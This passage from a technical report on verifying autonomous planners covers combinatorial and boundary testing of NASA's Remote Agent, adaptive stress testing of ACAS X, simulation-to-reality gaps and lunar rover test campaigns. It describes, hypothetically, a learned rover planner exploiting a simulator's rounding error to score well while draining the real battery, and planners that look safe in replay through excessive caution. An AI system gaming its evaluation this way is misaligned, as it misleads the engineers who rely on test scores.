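| 6 | normal | 13:00 | 14:00 | 39 |
| 7 | warm | 11:00 | 16:00 | 39 |
| 8 | warm | 12:00 | 14:00 | 20 |
| 9 | warm | 13:00 | 15:00 | 0 |

A tester can build the table by hand, starting with the nine combinations of morning and shadow. The orbiter times are 14, 15, 16 for the cold mornings, and the sequence moves along by one for each new kind of morning, giving 15, 16, 14 and then 16, 14, 15. The images follow the same method, but their sequence moves the other way.

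The four columns form six pairs of columns, and each has nine pairs of values, which makes 54 pairs of values in total. Every test contains six of them, so nine tests cover all 54 with no repeats. An all-values set for these conditions would also have nine tests but cover only 30 pairs.

The table still covers only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. If the planner fails only when the morning is cold, the shadow comes at 13:00 and the orbiter passes at 14:00, all nine tests will pass. Tests 1, 3 and 6 each contain two of those values, but no test contains all three.

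All-pairs sets grow slowly. For k parameters with v values each, Smith and colleagues give the number of tests as proportional to

(v/2) × log₂ k.

Going from 20 parameters to 40 adds less than a quarter to the number of all-pairs tests, but nearly doubles the number of all-values tests. However, each all-pairs test differs from the baseline in several ways, which makes a failure harder to explain. The Remote Agent's analysts first assumed that a failed all-pairs test had the same cause as any failed all-values test that shared one of its values. They investigated further only if the test still failed after programmers had fixed that bug.

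### What the Remote Agent's tests found

Smith and colleagues sorted the bugs by type and by how the team found them:

| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Together, the two sets found 74 of the 84 bugs (88 percent) in the first two rows, but only 55 of the 109 interface and engine bugs. These totals include only bugs that were eventually found. Nobody knows how many remained, although the planner showed no faults in flight.

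The first row matters most for testing a heuristic, because a weak search heuristic often makes the planner run out of time. More than a third of the timeout bugs that the two sets found needed the all-pairs tests, compared with about an eighth of the incorrect-plan bugs. Smith and colleagues suggest that timeouts often come from interactions between several constraints, which changing a single value is less likely to trigger.

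They also infer that testing every triple would find even fewer new bugs than testing every pair had. That is plausible, but they are extrapolating from one planner, and they knew of at least one bug that both test sets had missed.

### Three values at once, and 25 boundary times

The team found that bug by luck while putting the software together. It depended on how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next observing window opened, and how long the spacecraft needed to turn from its thrust direction to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing is guaranteed to cover every combination of two such values, but not every combination of three.

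Smith and colleagues note that an equation relating the three quantities would have shown which values to test. Suppose the engine takes 30 minutes to start, the turn takes 10, and both must finish before the window opens. The plan must change when the window is less than 40 minutes away. Tests at 39, 40 and 41 minutes would check both sides of that boundary, while tests at 20, 60 and 120 could all pass without coming near it.

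Just before the experiment, once the mission's goals were final, the team applied this idea to the plan's start time. They used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 times at which the plan's structure would change, for example because an activity no longer fitted before the next one. They ran 88 extra tests at, near and between these times, and found two new bugs.

From the results, they estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan for only 0.5 percent of possible start times, or about 14 minutes in total over a two-day period. Ten random start times would have had only about a 5 percent chance of including a failing one.

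### When the goals change late

The tests had stayed close to the goals the mission expected to use, so the late cut from six days to two was a risk. The team deleted five goals and changed the timing and details of others, with little time left to fix any problems.

Smith and colleagues report the new timeouts mentioned earlier, but elsewhere they write that the new goals fortunately exposed no new bugs. These accounts are hard to reconcile, since their table counts timeouts as bugs. Whichever is right, the tests had given much less evidence about the two-day goals than about the six-day ones.

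A broader campaign would have varied the goals themselves. Smith and colleagues calculate that describing up to three goals of each type would take 140 parameters. With three values per parameter, an all-pairs set would need 175 tests, compared with 884 for an all-values set. The all-pairs set is smaller because each of its tests tries new values for many parameters at once. Testers would still need a program to write the goals for each test and discard any combination of goals that no planner could achieve.

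### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures how much of the input space or the model a set of tests exercises. Programmers often measure which lines of code their tests run, but this is a poor measure of how thoroughly a planner has been tested, because the same few lines of search code can process every rule in the domain model. In 2000, Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure for planners, and proposed three.

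The simplest measure counts the constraints in the domain model that the tests have used and the different ways plans have used them. If none of the small rover's tests includes a photograph, the tests don't cover its camera rules. A second measure is whether the tests cover competing goals. If drives and soil measurements both use energy, the tests should include a day with too many drives, one with too many soil measurements, and one when only the combination uses too much energy. The third uses slack, the spare time around activities, to pick start times at which the plan is likely to change. The 88 extra tests were a manual version of this.

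Two of the same researchers later worked on a different kind of coverage. In *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing*, Smith, Feather and Huntsberger (2019) applied combinatorial testing to MEXEC, a planning and execution program on a small satellite called ASTERIA. Their tool generates tests with known coverage of the inputs and can also cover pairs of events in different parts of the software. If the small rover's heater can start on time or late, and its drive can finish or stop short, the tool would generate all four combinations but leave out sequences the software does not allow. The researchers report that their approach uncovered potential issues, but they give no bug counts to compare with the Remote Agent's.

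Parjan and Gaines describe how the Perseverance team tracked test coverage with a table that linked each of 154 requirements for the planner's first release to the tests that gave evidence for it. Such a table reveals untested requirements, but it can't show whether a requirement tested in one situation also holds in others, so the engineers reviewed whether the proposed tests were adequate.

A learned policy has no list of constraints to count, so researchers have looked for coverage in what the policy does. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a thousand similar car crashes reveal less about a policy than a few different ones. Their method, quality diversity, fills in a map of behaviours:

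1. Choose measurements that describe a run and divide their ranges into a grid. For the small rover, these might be distance driven and charge left.
2. Run the policy from a random starting situation and find the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Keep the test if the cell is empty or if the policy scored worse than in the test already there.
4. Make small random changes to some of the kept tests, run them and repeat.

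The filled cells show how varied the tested behaviour has been, and the failures among them are examples of different faults. On three tasks, this approach found more varied faults than an existing tool for testing policies, without more runs. But a map of distance and charge would not distinguish a rover that stops safely from one that stops with its antenna pointing the wrong way.

Mazouni and colleagues also describe two related methods. Pang and colleagues' method keeps a starting situation to modify further only if it leads to an unusual sequence of states. Tappler and colleagues' method first searches for any solution to the task and notes where the search has to backtrack. A wrong decision near those dead ends can be fatal, so the states there make good tests, much like the Remote Agent's boundary times.

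### Baseline, extreme and random values

The team behind Earth Observing One's planner faced even more combinations. Each test covered seven simulated days and took a few hours on average. Cichy and colleagues calculated that just one normal and one failure value for each parameter would give 2³⁶ combinations, or more than 68 billion. At three hours each, running them one after another would take over 20 million years.

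The team began with a baseline scenario that included every type of activity the planner would command. The satellite turned towards its targets, made up to five observations, turned back, sent down the data and cleared its recorder. Reviewers had already used this scenario to check the domain model, so the team could easily trace anything unexpected.

They then took five values from the ranges they had set for each parameter. For an image's duration, these were roughly 0, 3, 8, 13 and 60 seconds, with 8 as the normal value and 3 to 13 as the acceptable range. Extreme values are good at exposing limits that the programmers forgot, such as an image with no duration. They are less useful when failures occur in the middle of the range, as they did with some of the Remote Agent's start times.

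To cover more of the range, the team also drew values at random from a bell curve centred on the normal value and wide enough that about 95 percent of draws would be acceptable. For the image length, this means a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. A 60-second image would be almost 21 standard deviations from the centre and would effectively never be drawn, so the team generated further sets that favoured values outside the normal range. Other tests varied the results of activities while a plan was running.

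Random testing produces far more output than people can read, so it depends on automatic checks. Besides a simulator that checked the planner's constraints, the team built a safety monitor independently of the planner's and executive's models. The monitor read the commands sent to the satellite and checked them only for violations of safety and operating rules. With this automation, the team ran more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months of testing.

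Chien reports that the team behind the Intelligent Payload Experiment (IPEX), a small satellite with the same planner, followed the same process with normal, off-normal and extreme cases. IPEX did not actively control its orientation, so the team had fewer operating rules to test.

### Searching for failures

Unlike random testing, search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes how genetic algorithms do this. The software runs a group of tests, scores them by how close they came to failure, and combines and alters those that came closest to make the next group. For instance, if the small rover nearly runs out of charge in one test with a cold morning and in another with an early orbiter, the next group might include a test with both.

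A method that searches only for failures can find cases that hardly matter. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into another's lane at the last moment, so a search will always find some collision. Their method instead searches for the most likely path to failure.

At each step of a simulation, the search chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. A probability model gives the likelihood p(x) of that disturbance in the current situation. The search tries to maximise

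p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ),

subject to the simulation ending in failure.

Each simulated run receives a score. Each disturbance x adds log p(x) to the score, which is close to zero for common events and very negative for rare ones. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A run that ends in failure also receives a large bonus. If a run does not end in failure, the further it was from failing, the more points it loses.

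Suppose the small rover plans to finish with 15 units of charge and fails if it has less than 12. Each of its three activities has an 80 percent chance of using the expected energy, an 18 percent chance of using 2 extra units, and a 2 percent chance of using 4 extra. With a bonus of 100 for failure, some possible days score as follows:

| Day | Charge left | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
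| All three activities as expected | 15 | 51.2% | −3 − 0.67 = −3.67 |
| Photograph uses 2 extra | 13 | 11.5% | −1 − 2.16 = −3.16 |
| Photograph uses 4 extra | 11 | 1.3% | 100 − 4.36 = 95.64 |
| Photograph and drive use 2 extra each | 11 | 2.6% | 100 − 3.65 = 96.35 |

The second day scores higher than the first because it comes closer to failure, which guides the search toward failures. The last day scores highest. Two small overruns are twice as likely as one large one to make the rover fail, so engineers should deal with the small overruns first.

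The small rover has only 27 possible days, but a realistic simulation has far too many to list. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances. On each run, it follows branches that have scored well or rarely been tried, adds a new branch, and completes the run with random disturbances. It then updates its estimates for the branches it followed, based on the final score.

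Researchers tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they searched over the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and returned to earlier situations by replaying the same seeds.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each. In 18 encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of these, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The system later reversed its advice, but the pilot could not respond in time.

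The 18 in 100 figure is not a collision rate, because the search was designed to cause collisions and the encounters began in dangerous positions. In about six million other simulated encounters, a later version had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700, some 20 percent lower than the system it replaced. In the other 82 of the 100 encounters, the search may have missed a collision, or none may have been possible.

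Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This helps only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they acknowledge that it can return a less likely one. The limit also applies to each path separately, not to the total probability of failure. For the small rover, no single failing day has a probability above 2.6 percent, but 23 of the 27 possible days fail, with a combined probability of 14 percent.

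Lee and colleagues also extended the method to compare two versions of a system. It runs both with the same seeds and rewards failures that occur in the new version but not in the old one. A team that has changed a planner's priority rule could use this to find out what the change made worse.

### Matching the method to the budget

When analysts' time is scarce, an all-values set is a sensible start because its failures are the easiest to explain. All-pairs tests require more diagnosis, which is worthwhile when there are many parameters or when the main worry is that the planner will run out of time. Boundary analysis needs someone who knows the model well, and much of the work is wasted if the goals change afterwards, so it makes most sense for a plan that is about to fly.

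Random tests are worth running in large numbers if the simulator is fast and a program can judge the results. Adaptive stress testing needs an even faster simulator. At three hours a run, 2,000 runs from a single starting situation would take more than eight months on one computer. The method also needs believable probabilities. Lee and colleagues could use a statistical model built from radar records of the whole US airspace, but a rover team has no such record for ground that no rover has crossed.

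All these methods test only the variations that researchers thought to include. In the ACAS X simulations, the sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed each instruction after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a collision caused by a pilot who ignored an instruction. To find one, the researchers would have had to add such pilots to the simulation.

A structured review can identify more things to vary in tests. For the ASTERIA satellite, Smith and colleagues reviewed 26 possible interactions between the operators, MEXEC and the satellite's other software. They asked what would happen if each action were wrong, missing, too early or too late. They found that an operator might upload a set of tasks that could unfold unsafely, so they proposed checking for this before upload. The review took six one-hour meetings with the satellite's team, plus preparation between meetings.

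## Simulators, testbeds and the gap to the real environment

No test setting behaves exactly like the environment where the planner will work. Engineers call the difference between a system's behaviour in a simulator and in the real environment the simulation gap. They deal with it by testing in increasingly realistic settings, from a few equations on a laptop to a real vehicle on rough ground. Tests become slower and more expensive at each step, so engineers need to find as many errors as possible in the cheaper settings.

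### Six test settings

Hobbs and colleagues describe a sequence that runs from simple simulation to physical emulation and then to flight. For a rover, a field trial can come before the flight. The small rover's tests might look like this:

| Setting | Test | Errors it can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | A program subtracts each activity's energy from the battery | Bad plans, failures under rare combinations of inputs | Leaves out most of the physics |
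| Detailed simulation | Models of the motors, heaters and ground run together | Motors reaching their limits, one device affecting another | Takes longer to build and run |
| Flight processor in the loop | The planner runs on the rover's type of computer, which exchanges messages with a simulation | Slow responses, badly formatted or badly timed commands | Needs scarce hardware |
| Hardware in the loop | Real motors and sensors replace some of the simulated ones | Wiring and interface faults, devices that differ from their models | Runs no faster than real life |
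| Physical emulation | A robot arm carries the camera past a model of the cliff | Trouble with noise, real images or physical contact | Reproduces only a few conditions |
| Field trial | A test rover drives outdoors | Trouble with natural ground and light | Allows few runs and needs many staff |

Much of the difference in cost comes from speed. A simple simulation might run the small rover's four-hour day in a tenth of a second, or 36,000 days in an hour, while a test with real motors takes the full four hours for each day.

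Physical emulation copies a vehicle's motion with real objects. An air bearing supports a model satellite on a thin film of air, so the model can turn with very little friction. Vehicles can drift towards each other in water tanks or on smooth granite slabs to test docking and other contact. Robot arms can carry two model satellites along paths from a simulation, often at a reduced scale. If one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a one-centimetre wobble in the arm becomes a ten-metre error. A planner that copes with this exaggerated noise has passed a demanding test.

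### Why replaying recorded data is not enough

In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions affect the inputs it receives next, whereas in an open-loop test it receives recorded data that its decisions don't affect.

Suppose engineers recorded a day on which the small rover took its photograph at 10:00, measured the soil at 11:00 and drove from noon to 14:00. They use this recording to test a new planner, which drives at 11:00 and measures the soil last. The recorded charge at 13:00 is 37.5 units. The soil measurement needs 20, so the planner calculates that it will finish with 17.5, and its plan passes the test because the heaters need only 12 overnight. But driving at 11:00 uses 55 units, so a real battery would hold 25 units at 13:00 and 5 at the end of the day, too few to keep the rover from freezing.

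Traditional spacecraft testing often uses data recorded from a simulation, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Such tests can show that the software accepts its inputs and runs fast enough on the flight processor, but not how a series of decisions turns out.

Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from self-driving cars. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examines what happens when developers update a learned driving planner. Six of 12 updated versions of one planner passed a release check that measured how closely the planned paths matched recorded driving, although all 12 scored below the original on all four closed-loop measures. In one case, the update reduced the average error over eight seconds by 1.5 metres while a closed-loop driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. Six versions also passed a second, similar check. Of the seven that passed at least one check, only three were detectably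 worse than the original, so some of the declines may have been due to chance.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons for such disagreements. A recording contains only the situations a competent driver got into, so it doesn't test whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. Comparing the planner with the recorded driver may penalise it for passing an obstacle on the left when the driver passed on the right, even if both were safe. Other road users in the recording usually don't react to the planner.

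Replay also hides excessive caution, because the recording moves the car along at the original driver's pace. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through roadworks, points out that the trade-off between progress and safety can't appear in replay. A planner so cautious that it barely moves may get an excellent safety score in replay and then run out of time in a closed-loop test.

Replay still has some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods on a benchmark that uses recordings and one that uses a closed-loop simulator. The overall rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The correlation for the collision score alone was 0.45, which can't be distinguished from chance with only eight methods. In *ContinualDrive*, replay also flagged all four versions of a second planner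 whose driving had collapsed. Replay can therefore screen out very bad planners with few resources, but a team that uses it to approve a release may approve a planner that drives worse than the old one.

Closed-loop tests with cameras are harder to build because the simulator has to produce images from places the recording vehicle never visited. *LaWanle* (2026) describes benchmarks that do this by reconstructing scenes from real driving logs and rendering each view from wherever the planner has driven.

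### A learned controller from simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues tested the neural network controller described earlier in most of these settings and then in orbit. It had to keep a sensor pointed near a target direction and away from the Sun. It ran on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite measuring roughly 10 by 20 by 30 centimetres. The network chose where the satellite should point next, and conventional control software turned the satellite. The network therefore made a simple planning decision, balancing the mission's target against safety without a plan from the ground.

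The team trained the network on a textbook model of a satellite's motion. They ran thousands of tests on the same model, using combinatorial testing and adaptive stress testing, then moved to a more detailed simulation of the actual satellite.

The team then ran ten processor-in-the-loop tests, in which the network ran on the spacecraft's flight processor while a separate computer simulated the satellite and sent back its new state after each command. These tests exposed an error in calculating the pointing commands. They also showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team reduced their frequency.

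For the eight hardware tests, the team added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove a set of reaction wheels. A satellite turns by changing the speed of these wheels. The simulation still calculated the satellite's movement, because the team did not measure the force the real wheels produced. Hobbs and colleagues say the ground tests as a whole uncovered design and integration issues, but the only two they describe came from the processor tests. They skipped physical emulation, mainly because the network did not process camera images or other raw sensor data.

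In orbit, the satellite's orientation was typically within 5 degrees of its simulated orientation. The largest differences came while it was settling after large turns. With an error of 5 degrees, the real satellite could break the 45-degree rule even if the simulation keeps the sensor 48 degrees from the Sun.

The team ran the simulations for this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. Nobody could have known those conditions precisely days or weeks earlier, so Hobbs and colleagues regard preflight tests as a source of trends and expected bounds. The close match is good evidence that the simulators model the satellite's motion well, but weaker evidence that the team could have forecast this flight. To test a forecast, they would have had to publish a range of outcomes before the flight and check whether the result fell inside it.

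Even the textbook model matched the flight closely. The processor tests were worthwhile because they revealed timing and command faults that a simulator with better physics might have missed. For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend developing the controller quickly in a simple simulation, using the processor to check timing and interfaces, and saving hardware tests for risky scenarios or final designs.

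Two other learned controllers have gone from simulation to space. *LeLaR* (2025) reports that a controller trained only in simulation turned a satellite to the required directions in orbit. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) describes a controller for Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. When it undocked, the robot stopped short of a target half a metre away, but within the acceptable margin.

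All three are favourable cases. Engineers know the equations for a turning satellite very well, and none of these vehicles had to drive over loose ground or grip an unfamiliar object.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator needs validation too. The basic method is to start the simulator and the real machine in the same state, send both the same commands and compare the results. Recorded data from the machine work well because the aim is to check whether the simulator responds to the recorded commands as the machine did.

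*X2Real* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, applies this method to robot arms. The engineers adjusted the simulated arm's control settings until its position stayed within millimetres of the real arm's under the same commands. They also made the simulated arm look like the real one, because the robots' controllers rely on camera images.

Such a check covers only the conditions engineers tested. If they match the small rover's simulated battery to a real one at 20 °C, they will learn little about how accurate the simulation is at −80 °C. Engineers who compare only individual movements can also miss errors that build up over a long task. If the simulator underestimates the energy for each leg of a drive by 2 percent, the error on any one leg will be hard to notice, but the total for a drive that uses 45 units of energy will be almost one unit too low.

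When real test results differ from the simulator's, engineers can use the difference to find what the simulator lacks. In the work on Perseverance's path checker described earlier, for example, adding camera errors to the simulation reproduced the errors seen on a test rover. Hobbs and colleagues describe a cycle in which a failed transfer from simulation to reality leads to a better simulator and then to retraining. A team with a laboratory robot can repeat this cycle many times, but a spacecraft team may get only one flight.

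Errors in a simulator become more serious when a planner learns from it, because training reinforces any behavior that scores well in the simulator. Suppose the small rover's simulator rounds the energy used by each command down to a whole unit. A two-hour drive at noon uses 45 units, or 0.375 a minute. If the planner splits the drive into 120 one-minute commands, the simulator rounds each command's energy use down to zero, and the whole drive appears to use no energy. A planner trained to save energy would probably learn to drive in these tiny steps. It would score very well in simulation, but the drive would still drain at least 45 units from the real battery.

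A planner that searches without learning has a milder version of the problem. It compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to favour plans whose cost the simulator underestimates.

Learned planners can also memorise a simulator's scenes. *LaWanle* leaves out tests in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, on the grounds that its game-like images and few scripted scenes allow memorisation. *X2Real* describes the extreme case, in which developers fix the simulator's random numbers so that a robot meets the same scene every time.

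Varying the simulator's parameters, known as domain randomisation, makes both kinds of exploitation harder. *X2Real* varies the scene's appearance, the task and the robot, including the camera position and the type of gripper. It collects its training examples in a separate simulated booth with less variation. The best of four learned controllers succeeded in 53.9 percent of tests under conditions like those in training, but in only 34.3 percent under unfamiliar ones. A benchmark with only familiar scenes would have made the controller look much more capable than it was.

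Variation also helps to test a planner that doesn't learn. The small rover's plan of photograph, soil, drive leaves 15 units of energy if the drive uses the expected 45. By varying the drive's energy, testers would find that the plan leaves at least the required 12 units as long as the drive uses no more than 48. They could then ask whether the real drive might use more, which is an easier question than whether the simulator is accurate in general.

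The range still has to include the real value. If testers vary the drive between 40 and 47 units, the planner will pass every test, and they won't learn how it handles soft sand that raises the drive to 65. But a planner trained on a very wide range may become too cautious for ordinary days.

### How well simulated success predicts real success

Robotics researchers can measure the simulation gap directly by running the same learned controllers on simulated and real robots. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains the two usual measures. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation shows how badly the simulator misorders the controllers. For each controller, researchers find the largest difference between its real score and that of any controller the simulator wrongly ranks above or below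 it, then average these differences.

Suppose three controllers succeed in 80, 60 and 50 percent of real attempts, and in 70, 40 and 45 percent of simulated ones. The correlation is high, at 0.88, but the simulator ranks the third controller above the second, so a team using it to choose between those two would pick the worse one. Their real success rates differ by 10 points, so the three violations are 0, 10 and 10 points, and the average is 6.7.

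The simulator in *X2Real* was a useful guide to overall performance but could be completely wrong about a particular task. Across tasks, one controller's simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.84 when the scores gave partial credit for progress, and 0.74 when they counted only complete success. The developers had trained this controller only on real data, so it could not have learned the simulator's quirks. On one task, it succeeded in 70 percent of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones.

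A simulator can also rank controllers correctly and still give the wrong success rates. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed two real tasks in simulation and compared three controllers on each. The simulated and real rankings matched, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case. If a controller must succeed in 90 percent of attempts, a correct ranking doesn't show whether any of them does. Clutter seems to make prediction harder. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 for five controllers picking up partly hidden objects, based on 295 real attempts and 1,000 simulated ones for each controller.

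Safety results may transfer less well from simulation to real robots than success rates do. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot arms could complete household tasks without spilling, tipping or hitting things. Across 12 matched comparisons, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task but only 0.09 for breaking a safety rule. With so few comparisons, the second figure is imprecise, and a true value as high as 0.6 would be consistent with the data. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. One possible explanation for the weaker correlation is that a spill can depend on small details of contact that hardly affect whether the robot finishes the task.

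The success and safety results can't replace each other, since 6 to 21 percent of the successful simulated runs also broke a safety rule. A team that measured only how well simulated success predicts real success would have no basis for trusting the simulator's safety results.

### Testing lunar rovers on Earth

NASA's Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration (CADRE) mission will send three small rovers and a base station to the Moon. The rovers will map an area and then drive in formation while using radar to look below the surface. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) reports that the rovers will work for about two weeks without a person approving each move.

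*Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes the planner and its tests. The four machines elect a leader, which plans for the whole team using MEXEC, the program that ASTERIA's engineers had used. Like Perseverance's scheduler, MEXEC places tasks in order of priority and rejects any that don't fit. A hardware timer outside the planner's control shuts the machines down after 25 minutes of each half hour. The planner must also keep each rover's battery above a minimum charge and its processor below 65 °C. Around lunar noon, a rover can drive for only a few minutes before its processor reaches that temperature.

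The engineers used five settings:

| Setting | What the engineers tested | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Planning alone | Schedules from chosen starting conditions | Any execution of the plan |
| Software simulation | Responses to tasks that start late, run late, end early or fail | The flight software and real movement |
| Dragonfarm, a set of the rovers' processors | The complete flight software, with different leaders and participants | Real movement |
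| Development rovers | Outdoor driving in JPL's Mars Yard, including at night | Temperature and charge sensors, and the fourth machine |
| Flight rovers | All four machines with their full set of sensors | Outdoor driving |

For the software simulation, the team combined six kinds of task with five outcomes, such as ending early or failing. They tested 22 of the 30 combinations, leaving out those they did not expect to occur, and found several bugs in the task definitions. They did not test a stop command that fails, although such a failure could be dangerous if a rover is about to overheat. The hardware timer would eventually shut the rover down, but a rover driving near noon can reach its temperature limit well before then.

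The simulator could not have revealed errors in the planner's resource estimates, because it used the same estimates to update the rovers' condition. The Remote Agent's testers had the same problem when they checked plans against the model that produced them.

The team knew some of these estimates were rough. In more detailed simulations, the processor's temperature changed quickly for about two minutes and then levelled off, but MEXEC could represent only a constant rate of change. The engineers considered splitting each task into parts to follow the curve more closely, but decided that frequent replanning from the measured temperature would help more, since each new plan corrects the errors of the last. Frequent replanning makes the planner less dependent on an accurate model, but only if the sensors work and the errors stay small between plans.

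In the Mars Yard, the development rovers explored areas of up to 22 by 13 metres and drove in formation towards goals 6 to 20 metres away. When one rover could not follow its path, the others stopped and the leader replanned, as intended. The flight rovers had to stay in a cleanroom, where they ran for more than nine hours on the wake-sleep cycle they will follow on the Moon. They responded correctly to sudden drops in charge and jumps in temperature. But they stood still during these long tests, and the air carried heat away from them, which will not happen on the Moon. No setting combined outdoor driving with the full set of sensors, so the team had to infer how the two would work together.

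No flight has yet tested that inference on the Moon. Rabideau and colleagues expected one in 2025 or 2026, and in May 2026 NASA still planned to launch the lander that year. By mid-November the mission, called IM-3, had not flown, and NASA's schedule listed it for early 2027, according to *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (Jspace News, 2026). The lander's builder has aligned the mission with a new relay satellite, which it plans to launch in March or April.

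### Conditions that no testbed supplies

Engineers cannot reproduce some lunar conditions together on Earth. A vacuum chamber can remove the air but is usually too small for a long drive, and no outdoor site has lunar gravity. Engineers can build a lighter test rover that presses on the ground as gently as the real one will on the Moon, but the sand under its wheels still weighs six times as much as it would there, so it may shift differently. Rabideau and colleagues also expect rocks and disturbed lunar soil to affect radio communication between the CADRE rovers, whereas Dragonfarm's processors exchange messages over Ethernet cables.

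Field analogues, places on Earth that resemble the destination, can supply part of what is missing. In the Mars Yard, CADRE's rovers encountered rocks, craters and wheel slip, and the night tests added harsh shadows like those on the airless Moon. Each analogue matches only some features of the destination, so engineers have to decide which features affect the planner's choices.

The effects of the real environment are often easier to reproduce for a planner than for a wheel or a camera. Gravity and vacuum affect a planner only indirectly, through longer drives, lower charge, higher temperatures and failed tasks, and testers can create these effects in a laboratory. If the small rover's engineers think that lunar soil could double the energy its wheels use, they can double that figure in a test without using any soil. They can also test beyond the worst case they expect. Ono and colleagues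 note that planetary missions already rely on representative and extreme cases when there are too many possibilities to test.

This works only for effects that somebody can anticipate. Earlier missions to Mars have shown engineers what the next vehicle would face. Ono and colleagues count 22 missions in NASA's Mars programme, with a launch opportunity every 26 months. A journey to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so a similar series there would take centuries.

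One suggestion for places nobody has visited is to validate some abilities during the mission itself, as each becomes necessary. A rover can try a short drive, send back the results and wait for engineers to study them. A spacecraft flying past a moon can't do this, because its planner must work correctly the first time.

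## How much confidence a test campaign gives

A project manager with test results still has to decide whether the planner is reliable enough to use. If the tests are a random sample of the situations the planner will meet, and it passes them all, engineers can use simple statistics to put an upper bound on how often it is likely to fail. Few planner tests meet those conditions, so engineers also need to know when that bound applies and what other evidence they can use.

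### The limit from trials without a failure

Let p be the probability that the planner fails in a real situation picked at random. If the outcome of one trial doesn't affect another, the planner passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a record becomes. Its probability falls to 5 percent when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

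p ≈ 3/n.

After 289 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/289, or about 1 percent. To show that a planner fails no more than once in 10,000 situations, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a clinical trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

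As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability would also depend on what engineers believed before the tests.

A limit of 1 percent is also weaker than it sounds. If the small rover plans once a day and each plan has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 90 days is 60 percent. If each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance over the same 90 days is just under 1 percent.

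Some systems need far lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

### Why the Remote Agent's tests gave no such limit

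The 1 percent limit does not apply to the Remote Agent's planner. Its testers reported 289 cases, but they did not pick them at random from expected use. They also reran the same cases after each round of repairs, so a final pass partly showed that programmers had fixed the planner for those cases. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability".

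*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which measures reliability. Acceptance tests need an operational profile, a description of how often each situation occurs in real use.

Boundary tests can make a planner look more or less reliable than it is. Suppose a bug makes the small rover's planner fail when the starting charge is 70, 71 or 72 units. If every whole number from 50 to 90 is equally likely, the planner fails on 7 percent of days, yet a thousand tests at 50 and 90 will all pass. A bug that appears only at exactly 50 units on the coldest morning in ten years would make the planner fail a boundary test at once, although it hardly affects the rover's reliability.

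Testers can still estimate reliability from an uneven set of tests if they know how common each kind of situation is and sample at random within each kind. They multiply each failure rate by that kind's share of real use and add the results:

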